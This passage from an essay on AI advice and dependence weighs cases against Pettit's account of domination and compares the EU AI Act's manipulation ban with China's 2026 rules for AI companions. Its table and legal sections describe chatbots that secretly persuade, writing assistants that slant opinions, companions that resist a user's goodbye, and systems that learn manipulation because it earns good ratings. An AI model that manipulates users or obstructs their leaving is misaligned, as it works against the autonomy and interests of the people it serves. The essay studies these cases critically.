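### Whether anyone can check the power

Philip Pettit's test applies even to power that its holder never uses. In *Republicanism* (1997), he wrote that one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases every day, but only because his master lets him. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so the test can apply to an adviser that never forces anyone.

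By this standard, the position of the woman who relied on a financial adviser for ten years is therefore unacceptable, even though she approves of the advice and can leave. So is a company's hold over people who send whatever its assistant drafts.

Critics object that Pettit's definition counts too much as domination. It would include a surgeon who could harm an unconscious patient, and a friend whose advice someone follows without checking it. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that the definition makes everyone always dominated, because any large enough group of people could combine against any one person and nobody could stop them. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer had argued earlier that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a company that is very unlikely to corrupt its advice takes away very little of its users' freedom.

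Defenders can answer that a surgeon works among colleagues, under a licence and within reach of the courts, and that a crowd has no power until it organises. The second answer is weaker, because crowds can organise quickly. The objection is much weaker if domination comes in degrees, and the case of the financial adviser suggests a way to measure them. The owner has more power the further the advice could worsen before the client would be better off leaving, and a good rival narrows that margin. On this scale, a friend's unchecked advice about restaurants counts as almost no domination. Carter and Kramer are right that likelihood matters too, but it is hard to estimate for an AI company, whose owners and software can change faster than a user can recover a lost skill.

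Pettit's test can also be too lenient. Domination requires a party that dominates, so gradual disempowerment passes the test if people lose their influence through competition and nobody gains power over them. The test also allows some steering by the powerful. *Power to Nudge* argues that a government can nudge people without dominating them if it does so openly and under democratic control, and that public nudges can limit the unchecked power of companies.

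### The cases side by side

The table applies the five tests to nine cases. Some entries are judgment calls, and the last two cases are invented.

| Case | Easy to leave | Defensible in public | Not hidden | Approved by own standards | No unchecked power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension default | Passes | Passes | Passes if announced | Passes for most on joining, less clear on rate and fund | Mostly passes |
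| Ranked feed | Passes, but effects can last | Passes | Partly fails | Unclear if tastes change | Partly fails |
| Choice engine that recommends | Passes | Passes | Passes if it shows its assumptions | Passes at first | Depends on rivals |
| Secretly persuasive chatbot | Fails, since users don't know what to avoid | Fails | Fails | Unclear | Fails |
| Slanted writing assistant | Fails for the same reason | Fails | Fails | Unclear | Fails |
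| Claude's verdicts on request | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes for most, but some regret | Depends on rivals |
| Companion that resists a goodbye | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails for those who want to go | Fails for attached users |
| Adviser relied on for ten years | Passes only in form | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Whispering earring | Passes only in form | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

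Only the test for unchecked power clearly catches the last two cases, but it also clearly passes the fewest cases. Catching slow dependence therefore requires accepting some false alarms or measuring how much power the adviser has. The test for hidden influence is easier to satisfy, but it misses anything people knowingly accept.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans certain practices. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A practice is illegal under this ban only if it meets all four of the ban's elements. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain each element.

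The ban applies only if somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. It therefore covers both the company that makes a chatbot and the one that uses it on customers. An ordinary pension default is not covered, because it needs only a form.

To fall under the EU AI Act's ban, a system must use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the other two kinds to amendments from the European Parliament. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. An assistant that compared two tax plans and played down the cost of one might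 meet this condition.

"Purposefully" is a misleading word here, because no human has to intend the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques earn it good ratings from people. But a provider that has taken suitable precautions is not liable for incidental manipulation. The lawmakers also agree with Noggle and Klenk that the influence does not have to be hidden. *Recital 29*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.

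The technique must have the aim or effect of **materially distorting behaviour**. It must "appreciably" impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, as in consumer law, but they may consider a particular individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. They only have to show that the distortion is likely, not that it has already happened.

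**Significant harm.** The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can build up over time. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. The provider must also have been able to foresee the harm.

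Steering that benefits people will usually fall outside the ban because of this last element. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Its users may suffer some discomfort and stress, but the health benefits outweigh this, so the European Commission does not consider significant harm likely. In another example, about a system that teaches languages subliminally, the Commission relies on the users' free and informed consent, but it doesn't mention consent in the smoking example. The ban apparently would not apply to a company that secretly steered people for their own good.

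The harm requirement is odd, because the Commission describes the ban's purpose as protecting people's autonomy as well as their well-being. An influence can violate autonomy without doing any other damage, as Susser and colleagues would say of the hidden chatbot therapist, but that violation alone is not enough for the ban to apply. Tegmark's invisible guardian would therefore have a good defence in a European court if it did not harm anyone's health or finances.

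A slanted writing assistant would probably escape the ban too. It uses a hidden technique and can change what people think, but it is hard to say what significant harm a person suffers by becoming a little more opposed to the death penalty. The guidelines allow broader harm to society to be counted alongside harm to individuals, but don't provide for counting it instead. The ban is therefore weakest against the effect that matters most here, a small shift in the opinions of millions of people.

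The threshold is this high because companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban's scope narrowly for the same reason. Without the harm requirement, a shopping app that used AI to choose soothing music might risk a fine meant for the worst offenders.

Other European laws cover some of the remaining cases. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. Consumer law could therefore apply to a choice engine that ranked its owner's funds slightly too high. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms. Both laws do more to regulate sales and interface design than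 influence on people's opinions.

Companion apps come closer to the ban. The guidelines give the example of a companion that makes users emotionally dependent on it, with potential harms such as suicidal behaviour. They allow a companion whose human-like manner merely makes people more engaged, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Most pleas for users to stay a little longer would fall between the two, and authorities would have to judge them case by case.

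Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the European Union has since added two prohibitions to Article 5 through an amending law published in July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that they took effect on 2 December and concern child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who have not consented. Neither prohibition deals with steering or dependence.

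### What Chinese law requires of companions

China has a rule aimed directly at dependence. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The December 2025 draft left it unclear whether the rules would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final version applies to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Exclusions include customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools, provided they involve no such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

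Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Like the European ban, these clauses require some damage. Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, even if no damage results, according to the full text in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation.

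A company could deny having such a goal, just as the company behind Feed O could truthfully say that it only wanted people to spend more time. The more specific duties are easier to enforce:

- When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation.
- The provider must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must give a prominent reminder that they are talking to an AI if they show signs of excessive dependence.
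- Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history.
- A provider that intends to close a service must tell users in advance if it can.

The duty to let people leave would cover most of the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. An inspector could check compliance by repeating their test of 200 goodbyes, without having to prove that anyone came to harm. That is an advantage over the European ban, as is dealing with an obstacle to leaving before the user becomes attached. Although the right to copy one's history would not bring back Rui, it removes another obstacle to leaving.

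The rules do much less about lost judgment and skill. Someone who lets an assistant make her financial decisions for ten years may have no emotional tie to it, and the exclusion for work assistants and question answering would probably leave her unprotected. Claude's conversations about relationships are harder to classify, because they concern emotions but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't exist mainly to provide emotional company. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a Chinese legal study, likewise criticises the Measures for unclear concepts and for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. It argues that regulators should consider people's mental state. The Measures give special protection to minors and the elderly, but the Claude study found that a crisis can make adults of any age vulnerable.

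A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a small fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if it has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities can also suspend the service, which would be a stronger threat to a large company. Providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month must also submit safety assessments that cover how long people use the service, which gives regulators some of the information they would need to notice growing dependence.

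The same Measures also require companions to respect "core socialist values" and prohibit content that the government considers a threat to its interests. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compared the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. The American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, leave the relationship to the user and step in mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China's approach builds social values into the product. By Pettit's test, this is a serious drawback. The Measures reduce the company's power over a lonely user, but they give the state a say in what her companion tells her, and she can do little to check the state.

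### Which differences matter most

Who sets the goal matters a good deal, and it is the main difference between Google Maps and a ranked feed. Tuzet's *Legal nudges and the harm principle* (2025) shows why it can be hard to tell who sets it. A gambler may play for money or for the thrill. A student goes to class to learn, pass her exams and eventually get a job, so one end can be a means to another. If the end is to live well, every adviser is only helping with the means, but if it is to smoke this cigarette now, any advice against smoking overrides it.

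A company could defend nearly any steering by describing the user's goal broadly enough. A practical check is whether the user named a goal specific enough that she would notice if she missed it. A driver who asked for directions to the railway station will notice if she arrives at the airport, but someone who asked an assistant to improve her life has no comparable way to tell, so the assistant or its owner will in effect decide what improvement means.

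Rival sources of guidance also matter, if they are independent and easy to switch to. The pension default is an exception. A new recruit has only one employer and so only one default, but she needs a rival less because she can change the contribution herself and because everyone hired with her gets the same form.

That uniformity also let Madrian and Shea measure the effect, as anyone with the company's records could have done. Outsiders can measure the effect of a ranked feed if they find enough volunteers, but not the full effect of a writing assistant that everyone already uses. This difference matters because users are poor judges of how they are influenced. If neither they nor anyone else can detect an influence, they have no reason to use an exit or a rival, however good it is.

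Finally, people differ in how well they could manage alone. A worker who opts out of a pension plan loses her employer's contribution but can still save. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found about as many polyps after they stopped using the AI as they had before they started. The earring's wearers could not have managed everyday tasks without it. Leaving can be a real option for someone who can cope alone, or for someone who has lost some skill but can switch to a good rival. The right to leave is of little use to someone who can do neither.

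The goal is probably the least reliable of these safeguards, even though people tend to ask about it first. An owner can change an adviser's goal overnight, whereas it takes years to build a rival or recover a skill. Asimov's Machines pursue the good of humanity, but they have no independent rivals, no engineer can check their work, and the world economy could not run without them. If their goal were ever wrong, nobody could do much about it. A cafeteria director who takes bribes from the cake supplier has a much worse goal, but her customers can see what is on the counter, compare it with the café across the road, and bring their own lunch.
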